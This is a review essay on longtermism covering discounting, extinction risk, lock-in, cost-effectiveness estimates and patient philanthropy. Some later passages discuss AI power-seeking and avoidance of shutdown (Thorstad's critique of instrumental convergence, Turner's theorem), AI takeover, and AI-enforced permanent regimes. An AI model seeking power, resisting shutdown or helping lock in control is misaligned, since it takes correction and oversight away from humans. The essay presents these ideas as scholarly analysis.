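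*Axiological Cluelessness* doubts that we can project any trend that far ahead. It cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert political forecasts declined toward chance about five years out, but the future in question lasts for millions of years. If we are completely ignorant about that future, the paper argues, we should consider good and bad futures equally likely, which makes the expected value zero. Preventing extinction would then matter only for the people who would otherwise be killed, and some global health charities would do more good for the same money.

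This argument is too quick to infer from ignorance that the expected value is zero. Whether lives will be worth living on average is a much coarser question than the ones Tetlock's experts got wrong, and the expected value would be zero only if the good and bad possibilities balanced exactly. Suppose there will be 10²⁴ future lives, all worth 1 or all worth −1. If the chance that they are good is 50.001%, the expected value is 2 × 10¹⁹, but if it is 49.999%, the expected value is −2 × 10¹⁹. For a maximiser this may be worse than a value of zero, because whether the expected value is hugely positive or hugely negative depends on a difference in probability that nobody can estimate.

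Counting wild animals could make the total value of life on Earth negative. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10¹³ wild vertebrates are alive today, more than a thousand for every person. If a year of human life is worth 1 on average, Earth's total would be negative whenever a year of the average wild vertebrate's life was worth less than about −0.001. Tarsney and Thomas think the average welfare of wild animals is probably close to zero, because so many die young, and plausibly negative if welfare consists of pleasure and pain.

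However, these animals affect the value of human survival only insofar as people change how many of them there are and how well they live. By one estimate, the total mass of wild mammals halved during the twentieth century. If those animals' lives were bad overall, the decline counts in favour of humanity. The billions of animals on factory farms count against it, and people could end factory farming or take it to other planets.

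Digital minds, if they are possible, would matter even more. In the Solar System scenarios, adding them raises the number of future lives from 10²⁷ to 10³⁰, so they would outnumber biological people by about a thousand to one. Their designers might be able to choose what they enjoy, which would make very good lives easy to create. The same control would let an owner copy a suffering worker a billion times, if the suffering did not affect the work. We can learn little from trends in human welfare about which outcome is more likely, so someone optimistic about human lives might reasonably be unsure whether the total value of the future would be positive or negative.

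On the total view, preventing extinction does harm if the expected value of the future is negative. Greaves and MacAskill point out that their argument about AI would still hold in that case, because making a long-lasting civilisation less bad is worth as much as making one better.

### Discounting for wealth, for risk and for time itself

Economists routinely count later benefits for less, which seems to conflict with treating every life equally whenever it is lived. Their usual formula goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, mathematician and economist:

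r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly rate at which a planner discounts future consumption, meaning the goods and services people use. The term δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, which reduces the weight of future welfare only because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich. With growth of 2% a year, people will be twice as rich in 35 years, so a pound spent on them then will do as much good as 50p spent on people now. The discount applies to money and doesn't change how much a person's welfare counts. A planner can therefore discount money at 2% a year and still count a death in 2500 as equal to a death today. If people became poorer, ηg would be negative and future money would count for more.

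The chance of extinction gives another reason to discount, because a benefit planned for people who never exist is wasted. One economist quoted by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate* suggested a risk of about 0.2% a year, which would give humanity a 13.5% chance of surviving another thousand years. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends discounting future welfare to allow for outcomes that a planner's model leaves out. Estimates of the expected number of future lives should already include such risks, so discounting them again for these risks would count the risks twice. The risk may also change, and an agent who reduces it makes later benefits more likely, and so more valuable in expectation.

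Pure time preference does much more damage to the case for longtermism. At 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts for 1/1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ of a life today, or about 1/21,000. An endless future of constant value is worth

1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + 1/1.01³ + … = 1/0.01 = 100

years of itself. The first century accounts for about 63 of those 100 years, and the rest of time for 37. Even if we could double the value of everything after the first century, this would do less good than doubling the value of the first century.

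This calculation assumes a roughly constant population, and very fast growth could partly offset the discount. The Solar System scenario has room for about a billion times as many people as Earth. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life's weight takes around 2,100 years to shrink by a factor of a billion. If people filled the Solar System sooner than that, the far future would still account for most of the total value. The rest of the galaxy would hardly count, since even light takes tens of thousands of years to cross it.

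Valuing the future at around 100 years of present welfare can also matter for policy. In Clancy (2024), *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, faster science makes people healthier and richer but brings forward engineered pandemics that could end civilisation. Using specialists' risk forecasts, speeding up science is not worthwhile in one version of the model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. A steady future discounted at 1% is worth about 100 years, while an undiscounted one would usually be worth far more. Using the much lower forecasts of generalists with strong track records, faster science looks worthwhile unless the future is worth vastly more than 100 years.

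### The dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey agreed with Sidgwick that dates are irrelevant and called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981), Parfit argued that the usual practice of discounting future costs and benefits is unjustified. He and the economist Tyler Cowen later asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra had wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1% a year, Cleopatra could have counted that death as less than one 700-millionth of a death in her own time.

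One argument for a positive rate is that a zero rate would require people today to make excessive, damaging sacrifices for their many descendants. That seems to be a reason to limit what we can demand of anyone, but it doesn't show that later lives have less value, so someone asking only which outcome is best can set it aside. Another argument is that governments should defer to the preferences of their citizens, many of whom care more about the near future. But those preferences don't include the preferences of people who won't be born for centuries.

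A more interesting defence of discounting appeals to partiality. Most of us think that a parent may favour their own child over a stranger, and perhaps a generation may favour itself and its children. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that philosophers may agree on a zero rate because they have neglected reasons of this kind. Parfit had objected that partiality gives us no reason to discount grave harms. For example, a parent may spend more on their own child's education than on a stranger's, but may not poison the stranger's water to pay for it.

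Partiality also seems unlikely to justify a constant discount rate for ever, because we have no closer ties to people living in a thousand years than to those living in two thousand. One philosopher in the survey by Nesje and colleagues appealed to a Confucian idea of "differentiated love" to defend a rate that falls to zero within a few generations. If the rate is 1% a year for 150 years and zero after that, everyone born later counts for about 22% as much as a person today, which is a small reduction when the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴.

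Greaves and MacAskill describe a zero rate of pure time preference as a consensus almost universal among moral philosophers and reasonably widespread among economists. A survey of economists gives weaker support. In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked economists who had published on discounting for their preferred rate, and 180 gave a number. The most common answer was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. Only 38% chose a rate between 0 and 0.1%.

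Nesje and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers who had written on the subject. The median answer was zero, and 64% chose exactly zero, compared with 25% of the economists. Only 15 of the 29 philosophers who replied gave any numbers, so this is weak evidence of a consensus. Published dissents include *Government discounting controversies*, which finds that the arguments for a zero or near-zero rate do not stand up well to close investigation.

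Someone unsure of the right discount rate could average the weights that different rates give to a future life. If they had 25% confidence in a zero rate, a life a thousand years away would count for at least a quarter of a life today, however high the other rates were. This procedure treats a moral disagreement like a gamble between known outcomes, and people who are confident in a positive rate have no reason to accept it.

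## Whether an action now can change the far future

However much weight we give to future people, they give us a reason to choose one action over another only if our choice will still make a difference when they live. Many philosophers have doubted that it will. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, quotes G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that no one choosing rationally would rely on a forecast that went "beyond a few centuries at most".

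Greaves and MacAskill call the modern form of this doubt the washing-out hypothesis. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a school. We can expect the school to make the town better off in twenty years, and perhaps slightly better off in two hundred. We have no idea whether it would make the world better in twenty thousand years. According to the hypothesis, expected differences between options shrink over time, so quickly that most of an option's expected value comes from its near-future effects. If that were true of every choice, the size of the future would be irrelevant to what anyone should do.

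The hypothesis is about the expected effects of an action, not its actual effects, which may never fade. A late bus can change who meets whom, and so who is born, for the rest of history. But nobody can tell in advance whether those changes will be for better or worse.

### Persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill agree that effects wash out in some decisions. Their reply describes a kind of situation in which they would not:

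1. The world could enter one of several *persistent states*, meaning conditions that, once entered, we should expect to last for an extremely long time.
2. Some of these states are much better than others.
3. The world is not in any of them yet, but could settle into one in the foreseeable future.
4. Someone can now change the probability that it settles into a better one.

Suppose the better of two states is worth 10 units a year more than the other, and either would last a million years. Raising the probability of the better state by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × 10 × 1,000,000, or 100,000 units. The effect lasts because the state lasts, and nobody has to keep working to maintain it.

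It is easy to make a lasting difference if the difference doesn't have to be important. Tarsney gives the example of burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, where it will probably still be in a million years. It is much harder to find an important, lasting difference that someone has the power to make.

Preventing human extinction is the clearest candidate for an action that could change the far future. If humanity died out, it would almost certainly not evolve again, and if it survives the present dangers, it may last for a very long time. Preventing extinction also seems to require less foresight than other ways of helping the future, because we need to judge only that a future with people would be better than one without them, and we don't have to predict their laws or beliefs.

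*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) casts doubt on this second advantage. MacAskill wrote the essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. He also puts the chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. On those figures, human extinction would leave our region empty only about a quarter of the time. If the replacements would do as well as we would, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears. The far-future case for preventing extinction therefore also assumes that our descendants would not be much worse than whoever replaced them, which does require a prediction about what civilisations will be like.

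### How values or power could become locked in

MacAskill borrows a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. A locked-in society can still change. If one country came to dominate the world permanently, its government might change a great deal over the centuries, but the range of possible futures would have narrowed.

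No empire or creed has escaped change, which seems to be evidence against any such event. MacAskill replies that the causes of this change may not last. Rulers die, can't determine the next generation's values, and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after death. Inventions, natural disasters, rebellions and foreign rivals also upset their plans. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, could remove most of these obstacles.

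Suppose one government dominates the world after AGI and wants its constitution to last forever. It could train an AI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, give that AI control of the police and army, and store copies in many places. As later systems learned and changed, officials could reload the original to check that its successors still had the same goals. Rulers might also avoid death by uploading their minds or training close imitations of themselves. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. A regime that could design its future citizens to be loyal would not need to monitor them.

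A world government would make all this easier, because it would have no foreign rivals. MacAskill thinks that a world dictatorship would have lasting effects even if the dictator might later choose to give up power, because it would make permanent tyranny more likely.

Space settlement could lock in a division of power even without a world government. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds it first can keep it. The original division of the stars, whether by a race, an auction or a treaty, might then persist indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light. The division could therefore happen soon after the technology arrives.

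Permanent control could come in stages. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty years, and then use those twenty to gain forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

He expects the events of this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover, though this figure is a personal judgement. His argument explains well why past upheaval is weak evidence of endless upheaval, but it relies heavily on AGI and on developers being able to give an AI a complicated constitution that it will keep for millions of years. People who fear an AI takeover doubt that developers can do this, and if they are right, the goals that persist may be ones nobody chose.

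Historical evidence helps with the more modest question of whether small groups can steer events at all. Harris (2019), in *How Tractable is Changing the Course of History?*, reviewed the work of historians and sociologists for the Sentience Institute, which campaigns to widen humanity's moral concern. The First World War might well not have happened if the assassination of Franz Ferdinand had failed or the negotiations of July 1914 had gone differently. The industrial revolution seems to have depended much less on such accidents. A few intellectuals appear to have had real influence on American environmentalism in the 1960s. Harris concludes that small groups of thoughtful people can affect the course of history to a significant degree, but came to think that luck, which such groups cannot control, matters more than expected. These cases are too recent to show whether a deliberate change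 could last for a million years.

### What $100 might achieve

Greaves and MacAskill compare several ways of reducing existential risk with insecticide-treated bednets. Their calculation for pandemics goes as follows:

- The chance that a pandemic causes human extinction in the next hundred years is about 1 in 22,000. This is an average of two estimates by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie.
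- Spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would cut that risk by 1%. The absolute reduction is 0.01 × 1/22,000, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷.
- There are 2.5 billion lots of $100 in $250 billion, so each $100 cuts the risk by about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶.
- Multiplying by 10²⁴ future lives gives 180 million lives, which Greaves and MacAskill round to 200 million.

The table gives the expected number of lives saved or added per $100 on each of their three estimates of the future population.

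| Use of $100 | Main (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, pandemic preparedness does slightly less good than bednets, and further asteroid detection does less than a hundredth as much. NASA's asteroid survey did about twice as much good as bednets, but that opportunity is no longer available. AI safety is the only remaining option that does more good than bednets, by a factor of 4,000.

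The AI row is based on the assumptions that the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The second assumption is a guess, but the first was cautious compared with the cited surveys, in which the median estimate was 5%.

All these inputs date from 2021 or earlier, when the only major foundation focusing on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it. Changes in prices since then probably matter less than disagreement about the risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of pandemic risk ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. On the restricted estimate, $100 of pandemic spending adds 0.0007 lives with the lowest figure and 8 with the highest, which is hundreds of times more than the same amount spent on bednets.

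Greaves and MacAskill also reply to anyone who distrusts every row. They argue that a society could pay for research into what would help the far future, or save its money in a fund until a good opportunity appears. The sceptic then has to argue that no such opportunity exists now, that none will arise later and that research would not find one. This makes the sceptic's task harder, but the reply works only if later governments take the research into account and don't spend the fund on other things.

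### Why high risk lowers the reward

Even the restricted estimate relies on an optimistic assumption about extinction risk. At ten billion lives per century, 10¹⁴ lives would take ten thousand centuries. For humanity to last that long on average, the risk of extinction would have to be about 1 in 10,000 per century. Many longtermists think the present risk is far higher. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

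Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, works out what follows if the risk stays high. Let v be the value of each century that humanity survives, and r the risk of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4v, the value of four centuries, while with a risk of 0.1% per century it is worth 999v.

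Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, leaving later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival secures this century's value, v, along with a chance of the next century's, and so on:

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

The expected gain is therefore

(f × r) × (v/r) = fv

Because r cancels out, halving this century's risk adds half a century on average, whatever the size of the risk. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, but survival then brings only five centuries on average. Halving a 2% risk adds only one percentage point, but survival brings fifty centuries. Removing this century's risk completely adds only one century.

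A cut measured in percentage points is worth less the higher we think the risk is. Removing one point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

Thorstad tries several changes that might help the pessimist. In one, value grows with the square of time, so the tenth century is worth a hundred times the first. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 49,950v if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5v if it is 20%. In another, we reduce the risk in all centuries at once. With a starting risk of 20%, a 10% cut is then worth 0.56v, and even a 90% cut is worth just 45v.

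This is a serious problem for anyone who argues that extinction is both likely and astronomically bad, but it doesn't show that bednets are the better purchase. At a constant risk of 20%, surviving this century is worth five centuries, or 5 × 10¹⁰ lives. Each $100 of Greaves and MacAskill's AI spending then adds 0.05 lives instead of 100, only twice as many as bednets. But someone who puts the total risk at 20% would probably put AI's share well above 0.1%. If it were 10%, and $1 billion still prevented 1% of the catastrophes, each $100 would add 5 lives, which is 200 times better than bednets but far below the trillion lives on the main estimate. Thorstad himself accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable at present levels of spending.

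### The time of perils

The pessimist's best reply is that the risk is high now but will soon be very low. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" that civilisations enter when they learn how to destroy themselves, and leave if they learn to control that power.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one. If humanity survives it, the risk falls to a much lower level and the future from then on is worth V_safe. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth approximately

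f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V_safe

The factor (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries. Thorstad calculates the full value of a 10% cut when the risk during the period is 20% per century:

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

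Reducing the risk of extinction this century is worth a great deal only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. If fifty dangerous centuries lie ahead, humanity will almost certainly not survive them all, and making this one safer hardly helps.

The usual reason for thinking that risk is high today is that technology has given us new ways to destroy ourselves. Thorstad points out that this seems to imply risk will keep rising, since future technology will be even more powerful. The pessimist therefore needs a reason to expect risk to fall, and Thorstad examines three.

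One is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad complains that Sagan and Ord say little about how this would happen, or why it would reduce the risk so much. For example, countries might unite and care about everyone's safety, not only their own citizens'. But India and China each contain over 15% of the world's people, and even a country with 5% would have only twenty times as many people to protect. Even if that cut the risk twentyfold, from 20% to 1%, we would still be in the top row of the table.

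The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a better argument. As people get richer, extra consumption does them less good and they have more to lose, so it makes sense to move workers and research from producing goods to producing safety. In his model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. Under a range of assumptions, the risk climbs for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the main dangers, such as engineered pandemics, come from technology rather than consumption. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. And the result holds only if societies spend the right amount on safety. Each country has a reason to leave that expense to the others, and the pessimists themselves think the world has spent far too little so far.

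The third hope is space settlement. It would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at 1 in 10,000. Colonies on Mars would help much less against a hostile AI or an engineered disease that travellers could carry. Settlements many light years apart might have years of warning, but we are probably millennia from building them.

These objections show that nobody has established the hypothesis, but a pessimist does not need to be sure of it. Suppose a pessimist gives a 5% chance to a two-century time of perils followed by a risk of 0.01%, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%. They should value the 10% cut at about 8v, eighty times what it would be worth if they were certain the risk would stay at 20%. Thorstad's arguments don't seem strong enough to rule out a 5% chance.

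He also sets aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This may be the most plausible way to get a two-thousandfold drop in risk, from 20% to 0.01%. The AI-enforced institutions that Forethought describes could presumably stop people from building bioweapons as well as from changing the constitution. But a world made safe this way might also be a permanent tyranny, and its centuries could be worth much less than v.

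### How later events could cancel an effect

Tarsney models washing out directly. Suppose a grant saves a civilisation that would otherwise have perished. A later catastrophe might destroy it anyway. Or, without the grant, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived later and built a civilisation in its place. From the time of either event, the grant would make no further difference. Tarsney calls both *exogenous nullifying events*. If they occur at a constant yearly rate k (he writes r), the chance that the grant still matters after t years is e⁻ᵏᵗ. So k works like a discount rate, even though he gives future welfare its full weight.

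He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on pandemics would raise by p the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years, and he counts only the benefits that come after those thousand years.

Tarsney sets p at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work people will do in the next thousand years. He in effect assumes that the whole thousand years of work could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. He means this to be cautious, and other estimates are much higher. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety imply a p of 10⁻⁸, 500,000 times as large.

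If humanity stays on Earth at a constant size, Tarsney's results imply that each year of civilisation is worth about six billion years of healthy life. Multiplying by p gives an expected gain of 0.00012 healthy years for every year that the effect lasts. The effect lasts 1/k years on average, so the total gain is 0.00012/k. For this to exceed 10,000, k must be below 0.000000012, or fewer than one nullifying event every 83 million years. Thornley, in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, says that a civilisation confined to Earth would probably face more risk than that. The threshold is much easier to meet on more generous assumptions. If the grant cut the risk by one in ten billion and the future civilisation were worth a hundred times as much per year as today's, k would only have to be below 0.006, or about one event every 170 years.

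In Tarsney's other model, people settle the stars, spreading in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so an effect that lasts ten times as long can do far more than ten times as much good. The research is the better choice if k is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. Thornley reports that Tarsney considers this towards the high end of plausible values, so the research would probably be the better choice.

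Today's level of risk may exceed even this threshold. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk by 2100, if it recurred every century, would be about 0.0018 a year, thirteen times the threshold. But Tarsney's rate applies only after the next thousand years, so his model allows for a time of perils that ends before then.

Someone unsure about k should also give extra weight to low values, because the effect lasts when k is low. Thornley describes a person who gives one chance in a thousand to the space settlement model. Given that model, they allow one chance in a thousand that k is at most one in a million, and one in a million that the average star will support at least 10²⁵ lives at a time. For this person, the pandemic research is over a hundred billion times better than the public health programmes. But this result depends on assumptions whose combined probability is about one in a trillion.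 One of the paper's reviewers thought the chance of such densely populated stars might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but Tarsney found this overconfident.

The model probably suits extinction better than it suits laws or values. A good constitution can fail through a coup, a conquest or a gradual loss of interest, and another country may adopt the same reforms anyway. Unless something like MacAskill's lock-in occurs, k should be much higher for political reforms than for survival.

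### Doubts about catastrophe from AI

AI safety is the only remaining option that beats bednets on the restricted estimate, so much of the argument depends on how dangerous AI is. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises one of the main arguments for thinking it very dangerous. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek it. Thorstad replies that something can be useful without being worth getting by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, we would need to show that AI systems will want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

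A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues seems to support the thesis. They treat shutdown as a single state that an AI can never leave, and prove that most ways of reassigning rewards among the possible states favour keeping more options open. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep for ever. By the same theorem, most assignments of rewards would then favour Dreamland. He concludes that we can learn little about what a trained system will value by counting the possible assignments.

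This is a good objection to the theorem, but some of his other evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, which newer systems have long since overtaken, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and the answer was no. A sensible answer to a question does not show how a system will behave when pursuing a goal on its own.

Thorstad argues that the case for expecting an AI catastrophe is unproven, but he does not estimate how likely one is. On the restricted estimate, the chance of an AI catastrophe would have to fall from 0.1% to one in four million before AI safety did no better than bednets. His objections don't justify an estimate that low. They matter more if the total risk stays at 20% per century, because AI safety then starts out only twice as good as bednets and halving the 0.1% would remove its advantage. But if AI is less dangerous than people fear, the total risk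 is probably lower too, and in Thorstad's earlier model that makes each percentage point we remove from the other risks worth more.

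## Which people and which times have most influence

Even if some actions can change the far future, most people may never be in a position to take them. MacAskill measures a person's position by their *influentialness*, the expected good they can do at a given time by spending one unit of resources directly. The unit can be money or working hours. His earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), suggests comparing distant ages by a megajoule of usable energy, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

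Because influentialness is measured per unit, a billionaire and a teacher who can both give to the same research group are equally influential.

### What counts as influence

How influential someone is depends on what they could do, whether or not they do it. A person in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and had a chance to talk him out of politics would have been highly influential, even if they had not taken that chance.

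Influence also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer might have been able to shape all of later history without any way of knowing it. MacAskill would call that moment pivotal but not influential, because nobody could have used it on purpose.

When we compare ourselves with people in the future, we use our own probabilities. Suppose the right use of some money would do 1 unit of good and any other use would do none. We think we have a 60% chance of finding the right use, and that someone in the next century would have an 80% chance. By our estimate, the money would do 0.6 units of expected good if we spent it and 0.8 if they did, so we should pass it on, even if doing so loses up to 0.2 units.

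Mogensen (2022) points out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that this fits badly with the role of knowledge. If we use our own probabilities, the hunter-gatherer's ignorance seems irrelevant, since we can see how much good the best available action would have done. One solution is to ask what the hunter-gatherer would have chosen, given their own beliefs, if they had tried to do the most good, and then to value that choice using our beliefs.

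Finally, only direct spending counts. If we counted investment, earlier people would nearly always seem more influential, because a sum invested in 1600 could have grown into a fortune by now. MacAskill wants to know whether to spend or invest, so he needs to measure what spending achieves on its own.

He first applied the idea to whole periods, then extended it to particular people at particular times. His example is a farmer in the Central African Republic, who has no access to the opportunities that would make this the most influential century in history, even if it is. A donor with this in mind has to ask who should receive the money as well as when to give it.

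### Why a few people might have most of the influence

If humanity eventually fills many star systems, people living while it is still on one planet will have had two unusual advantages. They can reach almost anyone alive in an instant, while a message to the nearest star system takes four years, and each unit of their resources is a larger share of everything civilisation owns. But everyone on Earth shares these advantages, possibly for thousands of years to come, so they distinguish our era from later ones more than they distinguish some of us from others.

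Control over a decisive technology could give a few people more influence than their contemporaries. MacAskill thinks the strongest reason to consider our time unusual is how fast the economy and technology are advancing. World output grows by about 3.5% a year. Even at 2%, output after 10,000 years would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so this pace cannot last. If the future depends on how we handle a few inventions, we are most likely to come across them while technology is advancing quickly. Whoever controls them may have options that nobody else can obtain. In his post, MacAskill quotes C. S. Lewis, who feared that mastery over nature would mean "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

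Rare knowledge has a similar effect. If two officials have the same budget but only one knows which dangers are serious, that official can do far more good with it.

The last reason is that most people neglect the distant future, so anyone who cares about it can gain influence over it with few resources. MacAskill imagines an auction of other star systems, where the systems might take so long to pay off that most bidders would hardly value them. As a precedent, he notes that the United States bought Alaska for about $120 million in today's money, and that Alaska's economy now produces $54 billion a year.

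The advantage of knowing more than other people, or of pursuing a goal they neglect, can disappear as they learn the same facts or adopt the same goal. Rapid progress may also reduce the influence of people who plan far ahead, since it is hard to run a century-long project when nobody can predict the next decade's technology.

### Spending now or saving for later

Someone who wants to improve the far future could invest their money instead of spending it now, then leave it to younger people who share their values. Those people could do the same in turn. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the fund's share of the economy grows sevenfold. A delay of two centuries also sacrifices very little if civilisation lasts for billions of years.

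MacAskill places influentialness within a model from *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020), by the economist Philip Trammell. A standard way to write it is

good done = a × x¹⁻ᶯ / (1 − η)

Here x is the amount spent, a is influentialness, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its effect. If η is 0, a fund 17,000 times larger does 17,000 times as much good. If η is 0.5, it does only about 130 times as much (roughly the square root of 17,000).

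The fund may not survive that long. A government could seize it, a war could destroy it, or later trustees could spend it on something its founder would have opposed. The table applies the model to several yearly risks of losing the whole fund. The last two columns show how many times more influential the present would have to be than the time 200 years from now for spending today to do as much good as saving.

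| Yearly risk of loss | Chance of lasting 200 years | Required ratio, η = 0 | Required ratio, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 17,000 | 130 |
| 1% | 13% | 2,300 | 18 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 300 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 0.004% | 0.6 | 0.005 |

A modest risk of loss can therefore matter as much as two centuries of compound interest. Extinction would also make the fund worthless, but even if Ord's one-in-six risk recurred every century, it would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk of loss.

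Trammell described a few historical examples of such funds to Wiblin, Lempel and Harris in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'…* (2020). Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia to invest for a few hundred years. As Trammell recalled, Philadelphia spent its share after about a century, and Boston kept its share in bonds that paid little. A man named Holdeen set up a trust to enrich his descendants in a thousand years, but his children sued and a judge let them have the money. American foundations have to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, which would use up a 5% return, but trusts don't have to. Some foundations and religious institutions have lasted much longer than family trusts, so we can't infer the loss rate of a well-designed fund from these cases.

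Greaves and Tarsney conclude that the dangers reduce how much we should save, but not to zero. They think some more long-term saving would probably be an improvement today, when few donors do any.

### What saving gains when prices rise

The 17,000-fold figure also leaves out changes in the cost of doing good. As people get richer, it takes more money to improve their lives by a given amount. Trammell argues that donors can still do more good by saving, because most investors are impatient. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* gives an example in which investments return 7% a year and investors discount their own future welfare by 2%. The cost of a unit of welfare then rises by only about 5% a year, so a donor who doesn't discount welfare can do about 2% more good for each year of waiting. Over 200 years the money grows 750,000-fold, but it does only about 43 times as much good.

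This calculation is about raising people's welfare directly and may not apply to reducing existential risk. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which favours saving, concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing that risk changes over time. If we are in a time of perils that will soon end, a later fund may have little risk left to reduce.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that a donor could give $10 billion to poor people now and let them invest it at the same 7%. This is a reasonable objection to saving on behalf of the poor, but it has less force when the aim is to protect people who don't exist yet and can't receive the money.

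The best time for a donor to give also depends on what other donors do. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models patient and impatient donors who fund the same cause. In the simplest versions of the model, the patient donors spend nothing at first and the impatient ones spend nothing later. The impatient donors gain from moving first because they can leave the later costs to the patient ones. A small patient donor gains a great deal from waiting, because impatient donors are already funding the cause generously now.

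A donor convinced that this is the decisive century might still have reason to wait, because if the decisive year is 2057, the best plan may be to save until then.

### Whether later people will have more influence

MacAskill argues that influentialness has been rising, mostly because people have learned more, and that we should expect the rise to continue. He also argues separately that we are unlikely to be the most influential of all people.

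MacAskill begins with a well-educated European in 1600. Nobody then knew that an asteroid or supervolcano could end civilisation, and nobody could have prevented it. Educated people believed that witches could summon storms and that straw produced mice. They also accepted slavery and gave women and people of other religions lower moral standing. MacAskill thinks we should prefer that such a person had saved their money for us.

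The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is closer, because pioneers of computing such as Alan Turing had already seen possible dangers in AI. But researchers developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. A donor in 1970 could do little about AI or engineered pathogens.

In the interview with Trammell, Lempel raised some awkward cases for this view. He pointed out that some mid-century donors worked on preventing nuclear war and eradicating smallpox, which still look like excellent choices. Trammell agreed that there were arguments on both sides. He had already warned that it's easy to pick out the donors who chose well in hindsight, but we can't tell which of today's donors people will admire in fifty years.

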